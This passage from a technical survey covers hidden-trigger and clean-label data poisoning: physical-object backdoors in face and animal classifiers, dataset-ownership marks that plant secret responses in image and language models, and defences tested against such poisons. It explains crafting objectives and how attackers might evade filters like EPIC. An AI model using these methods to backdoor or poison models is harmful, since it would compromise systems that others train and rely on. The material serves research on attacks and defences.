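The original hidden-trigger attack pairs each poison with one patched image and brings their features closer together. The new objective only requires the poisons' average features to match those of the trigger photographs. If two photographs have a single feature with values 2 and 6, poisons at 3 and 5 satisfy the objective because both pairs average 4. Each poison can move as far as its own picture allows, and the others can make up the difference. But poisons at 0 and 8 would also satisfy the objective, so it doesn't ensure that the poisons spread over the same region as the photographs.

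All three variants retrain the attacker's surrogate on the current poisons, as Sleeper Agent does, and can use several surrogates at once. Dao and colleagues also save the surrogate's weights at intervals during training and pick from these at random while crafting the poisons, so that they work both early and late in the victim's training.

Keeping every pixel's change within a strict bound leaves fine-grained noise that is easy to see on a face. Their last modification replaces this strict limit with a penalty for exceeding the bound and for abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. This makes the changes smoother but lets some pixels exceed the bound.

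### Results on faces and animals

Dao and colleagues photographed ten volunteers with seven objects, taking 9,790 pictures with a trigger and 3,344 without. They added 90 public figures from an existing collection to make a task with 100 identities. For animals, they combined a public set of 45 mammals with their own cat photographs, 1,406 of which included a tennis ball, a phone or a book.

The victim started from either a ResNet50 pre-trained on faces or a ResNet18 pre-trained on ImageNet. The attacker knew the architecture and altered 10 percent of the target class, or 26 to 30 pictures, keeping each alteration within a strict bound of 16. The table gives attack success when the victim retrained only the last layer and when it retrained all layers.

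| Trigger | Layers retrained | Mislabelled photos | Parameter matching | Gradient matching | Feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | Last | 99.3% | 88.6% | 95.2% | 98.2% |
| | All | 99.5% | 65.8% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Fake beard | Last | 99.7% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |
| | All | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Tennis ball | Last | 89.9% | 93.8% | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| | All | 73.0% | 26.9% | 75.3% | 59.2% |
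| Phone | Last | 77.9% | 84.7% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| | All | 56.4% | 2.2% | 61.5% | 32.2% |

Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 2 percentage points in every case. Adding correctly labelled pictures of the target class with the trigger in view did not work, as Turner and colleagues also found for pasted patches.

Faces were the easier task because sunglasses always have the same position and size relative to the face. On animals, Dao and colleagues report that their attacks consistently beat mislabelled photographs, but all three variants do so only when the victim retrains just the last layer. When the victim retrains every layer, only gradient matching beats them, by 2 points with the ball and 5 with the phone. Those leads could be due to chance, since each setting had three runs and standard deviations were as high as 5 points.

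It is surprising that faint changes to koala pictures work as well as actual photographs of cats with balls. Dao and colleagues explain that about 30 mislabelled photographs can't cover all the ways the object may appear. The two attacks had the same poison budget, but the hidden-trigger attacker had more photographs to work from. If the three animal triggers had equal shares of the photographs, the attacker crafted the koala poisons from more than 230 pictures of cats with balls, while the mislabelled attack used 27.

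The success rates may also be too high, because Dao and colleagues crafted the poisons with half of the trigger photographs and then measured success on all of them. If the phone attack worked on every photograph in that half, its overall success rate of 61.5 percent would mean only 23 percent on the others. The same calculation for gradient matching with sunglasses still gives 98 percent. The researchers also tried each trigger on only one pair of classes, and in earlier experiments with patches, success varied a lot between pairs.

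In a separate test that retrained every layer, the new gradient matching attack reached 74 percent with the ball and 66 percent with the phone. Sleeper Agent reached 63 and 51 percent, the new feature matching attack reached 58 and 30 percent, and the original attack stayed at about 1 percent or below. The new attacks used the softer limit on pixel changes and the older ones used a strict limit, which may explain some of the gap.

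The perturbation bound mattered less than it did for networks trained from scratch. These are the success rates for gradient matching with the tennis ball when all layers were retrained:

| Share of target class altered | Bound of 4 | Bound of 8 | Bound of 16 | Bound of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% | 39.1% | 46.7% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 62.0% | 64.6% | 71.0% |
| 20% | 68.9% | 85.7% | 86.1% | 88.6% |
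| 30% | 82.4% | 91.5% | 93.2% | 90.6% |

Halving the perturbation bound from 16 to 8 lowered the attack's success rate by less than 3 points when a tenth of the class was altered, whereas it cut Sleeper Agent's success on CIFAR-10 by more than half. One likely reason is that a fine-tuned network starts from weights the attacker can download, so the surrogate better predicts how the victim will behave. An attacker who can alter a fifth of a class could therefore use very faint poisons.

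The attacker needed to know the victim's architecture. Poisons crafted on one type of network succeeded at most 2.4 percent of the time on three others, even with a fifth of the class altered. Poisons crafted on four types at once succeeded 87 to 94 percent of the time on the three convolutional networks and 37 percent of the time on a small vision transformer. However, the victim's type was always among the four, so the attacker still had to guess a list that included it.

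The poisoned photos still contain traces of the trigger. When Dao and colleagues magnified the pixel changes, they could see the outlines of sunglasses and a beard on the altered faces, and several ball-like shapes on a koala. No training photo shows the object itself, but the search for pixel changes partly redraws it within the limit on their size.

### Similar objects that set off the backdoor

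A random coloured square is unlikely to appear by accident, but people other than the attacker wear sunglasses. Wenger and colleagues photographed volunteers wearing 26 ordinary accessories, including hats, scarves, masks and jewellery, to test how often these activated their backdoors. When the trigger was a bandana, more than half of the accessories activated the backdoor over 50 percent of the time. Hats and headbands were among those that activated it most often.

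The sunglasses backdoor was more selective. The same accessories activated it about 20 percent of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever did. This was because three people in the clean training data wore eyeglasses. When Wenger and colleagues removed them and retrained the network, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time. The network had apparently learned from the correctly labelled eyeglass wearers that eyewear in general does not indicate who someone is.

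Accidental activation may lead the owner to find the backdoor. Wenger and colleagues made accidental activation less frequent, but did not eliminate it, by adding correctly labelled photos of people in five other bandanas. This remedy is poorly suited to a hidden trigger. Dao and colleagues' attacker can only alter existing pictures of the target class, so how selective the backdoor is will depend partly on which pictures the victim has collected.

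Even when the training photos leave out the trigger object, the backdoor can activate when the attacker doesn't intend it to. In their 2024 version, Dao and colleagues found that similar objects could set it off, as could the trigger object worn by someone other than the intended person. Testing accuracy on clean photos won't reveal this if few people in those photos wear anything like the trigger.

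Physical triggers also weaken defences designed for pasted patches. Activation Clustering looks for training images that activate unusual parts of the network. Wenger and colleagues found that it missed 35 to 76 percent of their poisoned images. They suggest this is because everyday objects activate many of the same parts as clean photos do. Dao and colleagues tried 15 defences against their attack, and most failed. Two filters caught some poisoned images but often discarded many clean ones. One method worked well; it repairs the finished model by training it to imitate another model.

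A defender could also search for the object itself. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) describes a search that first computes a raw pattern that activates the backdoor, then looks through a collection of realistic objects for one that resembles it. The search examines the trained network, so it wouldn't need the trigger to appear in the training data. It might pick the wrong object, though, if the backdoor responds to many accessories.

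### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Dao and colleagues used real objects in varied settings, but they tested still photographs from their own collection on networks they had trained. Researchers have gone further in testing triggers that do appear in the training data. Wenger and colleagues filmed volunteers wearing the bandana in a new location, and the backdoor worked on 95 percent of the faces taken from the video.

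*TransCAB* (2022) comes closer to a hidden trigger. It attacks object detectors, which find and label the objects in a scene, and its trigger is a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear. The attacker hides a small picture of someone wearing the shirt inside a larger, ordinary one. A person checking the full-size file sees no shirt, but the training software shrinks the file, which makes the shirt appear, so the network still trains on the trigger. When 20 images among 14,041 were altered this way, chosen to show the front of the shirt in a variety of scenes, the detectors missed wearers in 90 to 94 percent of cases on average across 16 videos, though the rate for a single video could be as low as 52 percent.

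Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, also took an attack with correctly labelled images into the physical world, but their trigger is a computed pattern that appears in the training images too. More recent attacks on robots also include the trigger in the training data. *AttackVLA* (2025) inserts an object into the training images of models that turn camera views and instructions into movements, using a blue cube for tests on a real robot. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) tunes the texture, size and position of a 3D object so that the attack works with only 1 percent of the data poisoned. Dao and colleagues still seem to be the only ones to have used a physical trigger that is absent from the training photos.

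An attacker using a physical trigger also has to control when it is in view. *FIGhost* (2025), which uses fluorescent ink on traffic signs, points out that a sticker left on a sign affects every passing vehicle until someone removes it. Sunglasses are easier to control because the wearer can take them off. *TrojanWorld* (2026) shows an AI agent its trigger, a magenta sphere, for a limited period and tests whether the agent's behaviour stays altered afterwards.

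## Proving dataset ownership with a secret that is not in the data

Someone who publishes a dataset for research has no easy way to tell whether a company has trained a commercial model on it. The company keeps its training data private, and outsiders can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. To make a check possible, the owner can poison the dataset before release, altering some of the images so that any model trained on them reacts to a secret input. The owner can later test whether the company's model reacts to that input. The secret input does not appear in the dataset, so someone who copies the dataset can't find it by searching the data.

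Early versions of this check used BadNets-style poisons, which put the trigger and a false label in the data. Li, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark*, object that these poisons leave a working backdoor in every model trained on the data, including honest users' models. Anyone who learns the trigger can then make the model give a particular answer.

### A backdoor that scatters its answers

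Li and colleagues' remedy is a trigger that makes the model wrong but not predictably wrong. Their clean-label version uses gradient matching, as Sleeper Agent does, but the owner has no target class. The altered training images push the weights in the direction that increases

$$\ell(F(\tilde s), y) + \lambda\, H(F(\tilde s)) ,$$

where $y$ is the true class of the patched image $\tilde s$ and $H$ is the entropy of the model's output, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all the classes. The weight $\lambda$ was 2. The trigger, a black-and-white square, appears only when the owner tests a suspect.

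With 10 percent of the training images altered, a ResNet-18 misclassified 90 percent of patched source images on CIFAR-10 and 74 percent on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. Honest users would get a much less accurate model, since accuracy on clean images fell from 92.5 to 87.0 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 67.3 to 59.6 percent on the ImageNet subset. On CIFAR-10, its predictions for patched images also weren't very scattered. Li and colleagues' measure of dispersion, which is zero when every patched image of a class gets the same prediction, was 1.26, compared with 1.01 for Sleeper Agent and 2.25 for a version of their method that uses random false labels.

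To test a suspect model, the owner takes 100 images that the model classifies correctly and records the probability it gives the true class, with and without the square. If the average drop is significantly larger than a chosen margin, the owner concludes that the model was trained on the protected data. On CIFAR-10, the drop was 0.61 for a model trained on the altered data and 0.02 for one that was not, so a margin of 0.25 separated them easily.

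The margin is the test's weak point. When Li and colleagues queried the watermarked CIFAR-10 model with a different trigger, the probability still dropped by 0.19. Without a margin, this would have counted as overwhelming evidence, and a stranger with no claim to the data could have "proved" ownership. On the ImageNet subset, the square alone lowered the probability by 0.14 in a model not trained on the watermarked data. No theory establishes how far the probability can drop in such a model when a patch covers part of the picture, so an accused company could always dispute the margin.

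### Random keys with random labels

Bouaziz, Usunier and El Mhamdi (2025), in *Data Taggants*, avoid the margin with a different kind of secret. Each key pairs an image of random pixels, which looks like television static, with a label drawn at random from the dataset's classes. Static has no correct label, so teaching a model to label one such image an iPod shouldn't make it worse at recognising anything else.

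The owner marks the dataset as follows:

1. Train a surrogate network on the original data.
2. Draw 20 keys.
3. For each key, take some images that really do belong to the key's class. Alter them, within a bound of 16, until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the key with its assigned label.
4. Repeat step 3 from eight random starting points and keep the best result. Then keep the ten keys whose gradients match best.
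5. Publish the dataset with the altered images in it, correctly labelled, and keep the keys private.

Each key has its own set of images and its own optimisation problem. This avoids the drop in success that Geiping and colleagues saw when one set of poisons targeted several unrelated images. Bouaziz and colleagues also penalise changes that a person would probably notice, as estimated by another neural network.

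### How the test limits false accusations

The owner sends the keys to the suspect's model and counts how many of the assigned labels appear among its $k$ most likely answers. Suppose there are $C$ classes and the model never saw the marked data. Whatever $k$ answers it gives for a key, the owner drew the label independently of them, so the chance of a match is exactly $q = k/C$. With $K$ keys, the probability of at least $m$ matches is

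$$P(\text{at least } m) = \sum_{z=m}^{K} \binom{K}{z} q^z (1-q)^{K-z} .$$

With 10 keys, 1,000 classes and the model's ten most likely answers, $q = 0.01$. The probability of no match is $0.99^{10} = 0.9044$, and the probability of exactly one is $10 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^9 = 0.0914$, so the probability of two or more is 0.0043. An owner who treats two or more matches as proof that a model was trained on the dataset will therefore be wrong about roughly one in 230 models that were not. If the owner sees only the model's top answer, $q$ is 0.001 and two or more matches would occur by chance for only about one model in 22,000, but a model that was trained on the dataset is also much less likely to produce them.

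A single match is weak evidence, because a model not trained on the dataset has a 9.6 percent chance of matching at least one key. Bouaziz and colleagues set their threshold at an accuracy of 0.1 on the keys, which is one match out of ten, but the false-positive rate they give, 0.4 percent, is the rate for two matches.

The calculation assumes nothing about how the suspect's model responds to static. The model may well give every noisy image the same answer, but the result still holds because the randomness comes from the labels. The owner must fix the keys before querying the model, however, since someone who chose labels after seeing the answers could incriminate any model. An owner who expects a dispute would therefore need to deposit the keys with a third party in advance. Keeping the best 10 of 20 keys also weakens the guarantee slightly in principle, because the choice depends on a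 surrogate that may resemble an innocent model.

### Detection on ImageNet

In the main test, the owner and the suspect both trained DeiT-small, a vision transformer, on ImageNet with heavy augmentation, including blending images together. The owner altered 0.1 percent of the images, which is more than 1,200 in total, or roughly a tenth of a class for each key. Accuracy on clean images was 64.2 percent with or without the marks.

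On average, 87.5 percent of the keys had their assigned label among the model's top ten answers. The probability of getting eight matches out of ten by chance in a single model is about $4 \times 10^{-15}$. The paper reports a figure of $10^{-59.6}$, but this combines four separately trained models, and an owner with one suspect model could test only that one. Both probabilities are too small for chance to be a plausible explanation. When the owner altered only 0.01 percent of the images, the match rate fell to 5 percent, and at 0.001 percent it was zero.

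The marks are much less reliable when the suspect trains differently than the owner expected. The owner needs at least two matches, or 20 percent, to accuse the suspect.

| Conditions | Keys matched in the top ten answers |
|---|---|
| Same network and heavy augmentation | 87.5% |
| Same, but with 800 epochs of training instead of 100 | 85% |
| Owner's data cover only half of the suspect's classes | 62.5% |
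| Same, and the suspect discards a fifth of the owner's images | 72.5% |
| Owner expects light augmentation, suspect uses heavy | 32.5% |
| Owner expects heavy augmentation, suspect uses light | 15% |
| Owner expects light augmentation and a ResNet-18, suspect uses heavy augmentation and DeiT-small | 10% |

Bouaziz and colleagues describe the marks as robust even when both the augmentation and the type of network differ, but their results don't support this for switches between convolutional networks and transformers, in either direction. They tried six such combinations with four runs each, and the averages and standard deviations imply that only one of the 24 runs reached two matches. The marks carried over better between networks of the same family, though unevenly, with averages from 10 to 62.5 percent.

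*Targeted Data Poisoning for Black-Box Audio Datasets Ownership Verification* (2025) adapts the method to sound recordings and alters 1 percent of the dataset. As these techniques spread, more honest users will train on altered data without knowing it. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025), in *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*, argue that anyone who releases harmless poisons should declare them. A declaration would also warn dishonest users, though they would still have to find the altered images.

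### A secret response in a language model

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models trained from scratch. These models learn to predict each token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. The owner chooses a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a secret response of one, five or ten random tokens. A model trained on the owner's text should continue the prompt with the response, even though the training text never contains the two together.

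The owner needs passages of text whose gradient matches the gradient of the secret prompt followed by its response. With images, the owner can improve the match by changing pixel values slightly, but a token can only be swapped for another token. Bouaziz and colleagues therefore assign adjustable probabilities to the whole vocabulary at each position in the passage. The surrogate model receives an average of the tokens' internal representations, weighted by these probabilities. This average can change smoothly, so gradient descent can adjust the probabilities. The owner then draws the actual tokens from the adjusted probabilities.

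For each secret, the owner makes 64 passages of 256 tokens and scatters copies of them through the training data. The researchers trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 5 or 10 billion tokens. These passages made up less than 0.005 percent of the tokens. The models scored about the same as clean models on standard benchmarks.

The statistical test is the same as for images, with tokens in place of classes. The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens, so a randomly chosen token has a 0.04 percent chance of being among the 20 most likely continuations of a model that was not trained on the dataset. With four secrets and five-token responses, the 1.4-billion-parameter model matched so many tokens that the probability of matching that many by chance was about $10^{-55}$.

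Smaller models learned the secrets less well. In a test with five-token responses, the share of response tokens that ranked among the model's top 20 predictions was 100 percent for the largest model, 80 percent for the middle one and 20 percent for the smallest. Further training on a billion clean tokens left these figures unchanged. One token in five would match by chance only about 0.2 percent of the time, so even the smallest model's result was some evidence for the owner's claim.

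The owner doesn't need to know the size of the suspect's model. Bouaziz and colleagues trained the smallest of three models on poisons made with each size, using four secrets with one-token responses. Judging by the reported probabilities, it learned one secret from poisons made with a model of its own size, two from those made with the middle model and three from those made with the largest. The poisons also had an effect when the suspect's model split text into tokens differently from the owner's. On average, 59 percent of response tokens were among the model's 20 most likely predictions. But in that case the response isn't a uniform random draw from the suspect's vocabulary, so the exact bound on false accusations doesn't apply.

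The amount of poison mattered more than its share of the data. Bouaziz and colleagues trained on 5, 10 and 20 billion tokens, keeping about 150,000 poison tokens each time. The share of response tokens that ranked in the model's top 20 predictions was 25, 25 and 20 percent, respectively. If this holds at larger scales, an owner who contributes a small part of a huge corpus could still mark a model trained on it.

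The poisons that Bouaziz and colleagues print as an example repeat two- and three-token pieces of the secret response many times, even though the researchers write that the secret and the poisons have no sequence of tokens in common. The photographs altered for physical triggers carried similar traces. The full prompt and response are still missing from the data, so a search for them would find nothing.

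The poisons are easy to find because they read as gibberish, and a standard text-quality filter rejected all of them. The owner of an image dataset can hide the marks in ordinary photographs by bounding the perturbation, but this method has no equivalent bound to keep the text readable.

### Why an attacker has a harder task

These experiments show that gradient matching can plant a behaviour in language models and in large image classifiers trained with modern recipes, without any example of the behaviour in the data. Bouaziz and colleagues warn that a malicious contributor could use this method to insert biases or vulnerabilities. However, a dataset owner's requirements for success are much easier to meet than an attacker's.

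An owner can choose keys, such as images of static, for which the rest of the training data doesn't favor any label. Ordinary photographs work less well because the poisoned data has to override an answer that the rest of the training data supports, for example to make a model label a mountain bike as an iPod. When Bouaziz and colleagues used ordinary test photographs as keys instead of static, again with random labels, the match rate in the main test fell from 87.5 to 27.5 percent. After 800 epochs of training, it was zero, compared with 85 percent for static.

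The owner also needs only weak signs of the planted behaviour. In the main test, the assigned label was the model's top answer for one key in ten and for none of the photographs. An attacker who needs the model to act on its top answer would have failed at least nine times out of ten. But the owner can count the assigned label as a match even when it ranks seventh, and can combine the evidence from ten keys.

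A key is also a single fixed image, so the method is closer to Witches' Brew than to a backdoor. Li and colleagues' square, however, has to work on new images, and to achieve this they altered a share of the data 100 times as large.

Bouaziz and colleagues also tried Sleeper Agent as an ownership mark on ImageNet, altering 0.1 percent of the images, but it detected none of the models trained on the marked data. This may not be a fair measure of Sleeper Agent as an attack, because even the cruder BadNets method detected none. The problem could be the training recipe or the margin-based test they used for both methods.

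The owner's advantage is smaller with language models. An attacker who wants to fool a camera has to work with what is in front of it, but a chatbot user types the prompt and can choose a string of random tokens as the trigger. The attacker would still need the trigger to produce a harmful response, and *Winter Soldier* tested only random responses of up to ten tokens.

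## Defences tested against hidden-trigger poisons

Unlike *Checkerboard*, a hidden-trigger attack leaves no recurring pattern in the training images for a defender to find. The defender can still look for other oddities in the images, change how the network trains, inspect the trained network, or screen its inputs.

Saha and colleagues tested one defence against their original attack. Souri and colleagues tested nine against Sleeper Agent, using a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, with 1 percent of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a perturbation bound of 16. For two of the nine, the table gives the mildest and strongest settings they tried.

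| What the defender works on | Defence | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 85.3% | 92.2% |
| Training data | Spectral signatures | 37.2% | 89.9% |
| | Activation clustering | 15.2% | 72.4% |
| Training process | Differentially private training | 13.1% | 70.0% |
| | Mixup | 69.8% | 91.3% |
| | Adversarial training | 52.8% | 88.6% |
| | Anti-backdoor learning, mildest | 70.7% | 87.5% |
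| | Anti-backdoor learning, strongest | 59.5% | 64.6% |
| Trained model | Neural Cleanse | 85.3% | 92.3% |
| | Neuron pruning, mildest | 51.0% | 80.1% |
| | Neuron pruning, strongest | 3.4% | 16.6% |
| Test input | STRIP | 62.7% | 92.2% |

None of the nine pushed the attack's success below 30 percent while keeping accuracy above 80 percent.

### Odd images in the training data

Tran, Li and Mądry proposed the spectral signatures defence in 2018 and tested it on poisons with false labels and a visible trigger. The method assumes that the poisons form a separate group in feature space from the clean images with the same label. For the images with a given label, it finds the direction in feature space along which they vary most and removes those furthest from the average along that direction.

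Suppose a class contains eight clean iPod images described by two features, with four images at $(-3, 0)$ and four at $(3, 0)$. A poison at $(0, 12)$ is so far away that the images vary most along the second feature, and the filter removes the poison. If the poison is at $(0, 1)$, the images vary most along the first feature. The poison is in the middle of that range, so the filter removes a clean image instead.

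Saha and colleagues applied the filter to the class they had poisoned, although a real defender wouldn't know which class that was. The filter removed 135 of the 900 images in that class. Removing 135 at random would catch 15 of the 100 poisons on average. The filter caught no poisons in eight of the ten class pairs, 55 in another pair and 8 in the last. Over all ten pairs, it discarded 63 poisons and 1,287 clean images.

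Saha and colleagues attribute this to poor separation between the poisons and the clean images. But a filter that chose images at random would still have caught about 15 poisons per pair. In most pairs, the poisons must have looked more typical of their class than many clean images did, like the poison at $(0, 1)$. The crafting may cause this by pulling all the poisons towards features that patched source images share, which could leave them more alike than the pictures they started from.

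Abbasi and colleagues describe spectral and activation filters as effective against many mislabelled and patch-style poisons, so the filters' failure against hidden-trigger poisons seems to be due to the type of poison rather than a generally weak method.

The same filter did better against Sleeper Agent. Souri and colleagues trained a network on the poisoned data, used it to filter the data, and trained a second network from scratch on what remained. The attack's success rate fell from 85 to 37 percent, and accuracy fell by about 2 points. One likely reason the filter did better is that only the original attacker can decide in advance where in feature space the poisons will land.

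A filter can also help without finding every poison. Judging by Sleeper Agent's undefended results with 50 and 100 poisons, it would take about 75 to reach a success rate of 37 percent. If the poisons that survived the filter were typical, it had removed most of the 500. This estimate is loose because the 37 percent figure has a standard error of 10 points.

Activation clustering discards whole groups of images, so it doesn't fix in advance how many to remove. Against Sleeper Agent, it cut the attack's success rate to 15 percent, but accuracy fell by 20 points, which suggests it discarded a lot of clean data.

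That loss of accuracy may be due more to the test's setup than to the defence. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, tested activation clustering against Witches' Brew, the single-image attack whose gradient matching Sleeper Agent borrows. With a perturbation bound of 8 and 200 epochs of training, the defence reduced the attack's success from 45 to 11 percent, and accuracy fell only from 95 to 91 percent. With 40 epochs, accuracy fell from 92 to 84 percent. The attacks differ, but a defender who tuned the filter and trained for longer could probably keep accuracy above 72 percent against Sleeper Agent.

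### Changing how the network trains

A defender can leave the poisons in the data and try to weaken their effect. Differentially private training limits the length of each image's gradient and adds random noise, so that no small set of images can change the model much. This should work especially well against Sleeper Agent, because the attacker picks images with long gradients. The attack's success rate fell to 13 percent, but the network's error rate on clean images rose from 8 to 30 percent.

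Mixup trains the network on blends of two images and their labels, on the assumption that blending will destroy the poisons' faint perturbations. It lowered accuracy by less than a point and reduced the attack's success rate modestly, to 70 percent. The standard errors are large enough that the drop in attack success could be due to chance.

In adversarial training, the defender uses projected gradient descent at each step to find the small change to each image that most increases the loss, then trains on the changed images. This makes the network less sensitive to faint pixel patterns like those that make up the poisons. Souri and colleagues allowed the defender changes of up to 4 per pixel, a quarter of the attacker's limit, and the attack still succeeded 53 percent of the time. Training with larger changes might stop more attacks, but accuracy had already fallen by more than 3 points.

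Anti-backdoor learning identifies images that the network learns unusually quickly, since a visible patch with a constant label is easy to learn, and then trains the network to unlearn them. Five epochs of unlearning left the attack's success rate at 71 percent. Twenty epochs left it at 60 percent and reduced accuracy to 65 percent. The assumption fits Sleeper Agent badly because its attacker chooses images that are hard for the surrogate, so the defence may well be unlearning ordinary easy images instead.

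#### Removing poisons that stand alone

Yang and colleagues designed a defence called EPIC around the observation that many poisons do nothing. They tried different combinations of 500 poisons from Witches' Brew to find the smallest set that still made the attack work. When the victim trained from scratch, about 8 percent of the poisons were enough. In a feature-matching attack on a victim with frozen features, about 90 percent of the poisons contributed.

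Their explanation is that a bounded perturbation can rarely bring an image's gradient close to the attacker's when the gradient covers every weight in the network. The few poisons that succeed start from different images, and their gradients change in different ways during training, so these gradients end up far from those of their class and from one another.

EPIC exploits this isolation:

1. Train normally for a warm-up period of 10 to 30 epochs.
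2. In each class, choose a set of representative images so that every image's gradient is close to that of some representative. The representatives make up 10 to 30 percent of the data.
3. Assign every image to its nearest representative, and delete any representative that has no other image assigned to it.
4. Train on the remaining images for a few epochs, then return to step 2.

Suppose a class has five images whose gradients, reduced to one number each, are 0.9, 1, 1.1, 5 and −4. The best three representatives are 1, 5 and −4. EPIC groups the images at 0.9 and 1.1 with the one at 1, and deletes the images at 5 and −4 because each is alone in its group. One might be a poison and the other an unusual but harmless photograph, so the method also loses some good data.

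A simpler rule is to delete the images with the highest loss or the lowest confidence. Yang and colleagues found that this removed many clean images and missed most of the effective poisons. But they tested it on Witches' Brew poisons made from randomly chosen images. It might work somewhat better against Sleeper Agent, which starts from images that are already hard for the network to classify.

Yang and colleagues made 20 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 with Sleeper Agent, using a bound of 16, and trained on them for 200 epochs. EPIC reduced the attack's success rate from 78.5 to 11.6 percent and accuracy from 94.4 to 88.3 percent. The attack succeeded less often against EPIC than against differentially private training, and accuracy was 18 points higher with EPIC, although the two tests used different training schedules and class pairs.

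Losing 6 points of accuracy roughly doubles the number of mistakes on clean images. EPIC also did worse on Sleeper Agent than on Witches' Brew, where it cut the attack's success rate from 45 to 1 percent and lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. Yang and colleagues studied isolation in attacks on a single image. A backdoor covering a whole class may depend on more poisons, and some may lie close enough together to protect each other from removal.

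An attacker who knew about EPIC would want the poisons to form clusters. If the example had a sixth image at 5.1, the representative at 5 would have a neighbour, and EPIC would keep both. Yang and colleagues argue that forcing poisons to follow similar paths throughout training would take too much computation and weaken the attack. They add that starting from similar pictures doesn't produce such clusters, but leave open whether a better choice of starting pictures could.

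Yang and colleagues also compared EPIC with a defence that makes its own poisons during training and teaches the network to resist them. They tested both on Witches' Brew with the larger bound of 16, which succeeded 90 percent of the time without a defence. One version of the poison-making defence reduced this to 10 percent and lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points. EPIC's mildest setting matched that reduction and lowered accuracy by about 1 point. For a 40-epoch run, the poison-making defence extended training from 15 minutes to about two hours, while EPIC extended it to 22 minutes.

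#### Knocking poisons off their mark

The same research group also built a defence that keeps all the data. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, point out that a poison works only if a slight change to an image's pixels drastically changes the image's gradient. This is possible only where the training loss is high and changes steeply between nearby versions of the image. Another small change that moves the image away from such a point should therefore disable the poison.

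The defender trains normally for as few as five epochs and then computes a perturbation $\nu_i$ for every training image $x_i$:

$$\nu_i = \arg\min_{\|\nu\|_\infty \le \zeta} \; D_{\text{KL}}\big(F(x_i+\nu)\,\|\,F(x_i)\big) - \lambda\,\|\nu\|_2 .$$

The first term measures how much the perturbation changes the network's output probabilities, and the second rewards a large perturbation. The result is roughly the largest perturbation within the bound $\zeta$ that barely changes those probabilities. The defender adds it to the image for the rest of training, along with a little random noise that changes at every step.

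The computed perturbation falls mostly on regions that the network already handles reliably, so the defence adds random noise to disturb poison patterns in the more sensitive regions. Large random noise would also disturb the poisons, but it would reduce accuracy. Small random noise alone had failed as a defence in earlier work.

Liu and colleagues report that the combination makes Sleeper Agent ineffective with only a slight loss of accuracy. They also argue that an attacker can't prepare for this defence because there are far too many possible noise patterns to account for. That argument isn't conclusive, because Sleeper Agent already copes with random flips and crops by sampling some of them while it crafts the poisons, and an attacker could sample noise in the same way. This would presumably take more samples, and poisons that tolerate noise might be weaker.

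### Inspecting the finished network

Neural Cleanse needs only the trained network and some clean images, so someone who downloads a classifier can use it without access to the training data. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that would make the network assign images to that class, and it flags a class whose patch is far smaller than the others'. The assumption is that a backdoor makes it unusually easy to change an image's classification to the target class.

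Souri and colleagues tested only whether Neural Cleanse could identify the backdoored class. It never did, because the class's anomaly score stayed below 2, the method's threshold for an outlier, in every run. The reason may be that the method searches for a patch that works on images of every class, while Sleeper Agent's trigger only has to work on one. A trigger that makes the model classify dogs as cats needn't do the same for ships, so the patch found for the backdoored class might not be unusually small.

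Adversarial neuron pruning removes neurons that are abnormally sensitive to small changes in their weights, on the assumption that a backdoor depends on them. With the mildest threshold that Souri and colleagues tried, the network lost 12 points of accuracy and the attack still succeeded half the time. The next threshold gave 28 percent attack success and 72 percent accuracy. The strongest reduced attack success to 3 percent, but the network then misclassified five out of six clean images. The backdoor apparently relies on many of the neurons that the network uses to recognise clean images.

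### Screening the test input

The defender first has a chance to detect the trigger at test time, when it appears in the inputs. STRIP superimposes other pictures on each input and checks how much the network's answers vary. The answers should change with the overlay if the input is clean but stay the same if it contains the trigger, so STRIP rejects inputs whose answers vary too little.

Souri and colleagues counted the attack as successful only if STRIP let the image through and the network assigned it to the target class. By that measure, success fell from 85 to 63 percent, so STRIP stopped about a quarter of the images that would have fooled the network. The trigger's narrow scope probably also helps the attacker, because an overlay can obscure the source-class object that the trigger needs, and the network's prediction then changes as it would for a clean picture.

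Subramanya and colleagues proposed a defence for vision transformers and tested it on the original hidden-trigger attack. The defence assumes that the trigger is a small patch and that the network relies heavily on it when the attack works. The defender classifies the image and computes a heatmap of the regions that contributed most to the answer. They then cover the hottest point with a black square as wide as the trigger (30 pixels) and classify the image again.

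| Network | Attack success, before | After | Accuracy on clean images, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 55.0% | 49.0% | 71.6% | 59.0% |
| ResNet18 | 41.8% | 42.6% | 66.7% | 55.4% |
| ResNet50 | 34.8% | 37.2% | 73.9% | 63.5% |
| ViT-Base | 61.4% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 76.9% |
| PatchConv | 38.4% | 14.4% | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| CaiT | 83.9% | 31.0% | 85.3% | 74.2% |

The defence worked on the three transformers, but it barely helped the three convolutional networks and made them less accurate. Subramanya and colleagues scored the overlap between the black square and the trigger from 0 to 1. The scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 for the transformers and from 0.04 to 0.19 for the convolutional networks. Two other ways of computing the heatmap for ResNet18 made no difference.

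Covering the wrong part of the picture can help the attacker. With mountain bikes as the source class and iPods as the target, the defence raised the attack's success rate on ResNet50 from 42 to 62 percent, presumably because the black square covered part of the bike and left the trigger in place. On ViT-Base, the defence lowered the success rate for the same pair from 68 to 30 percent.

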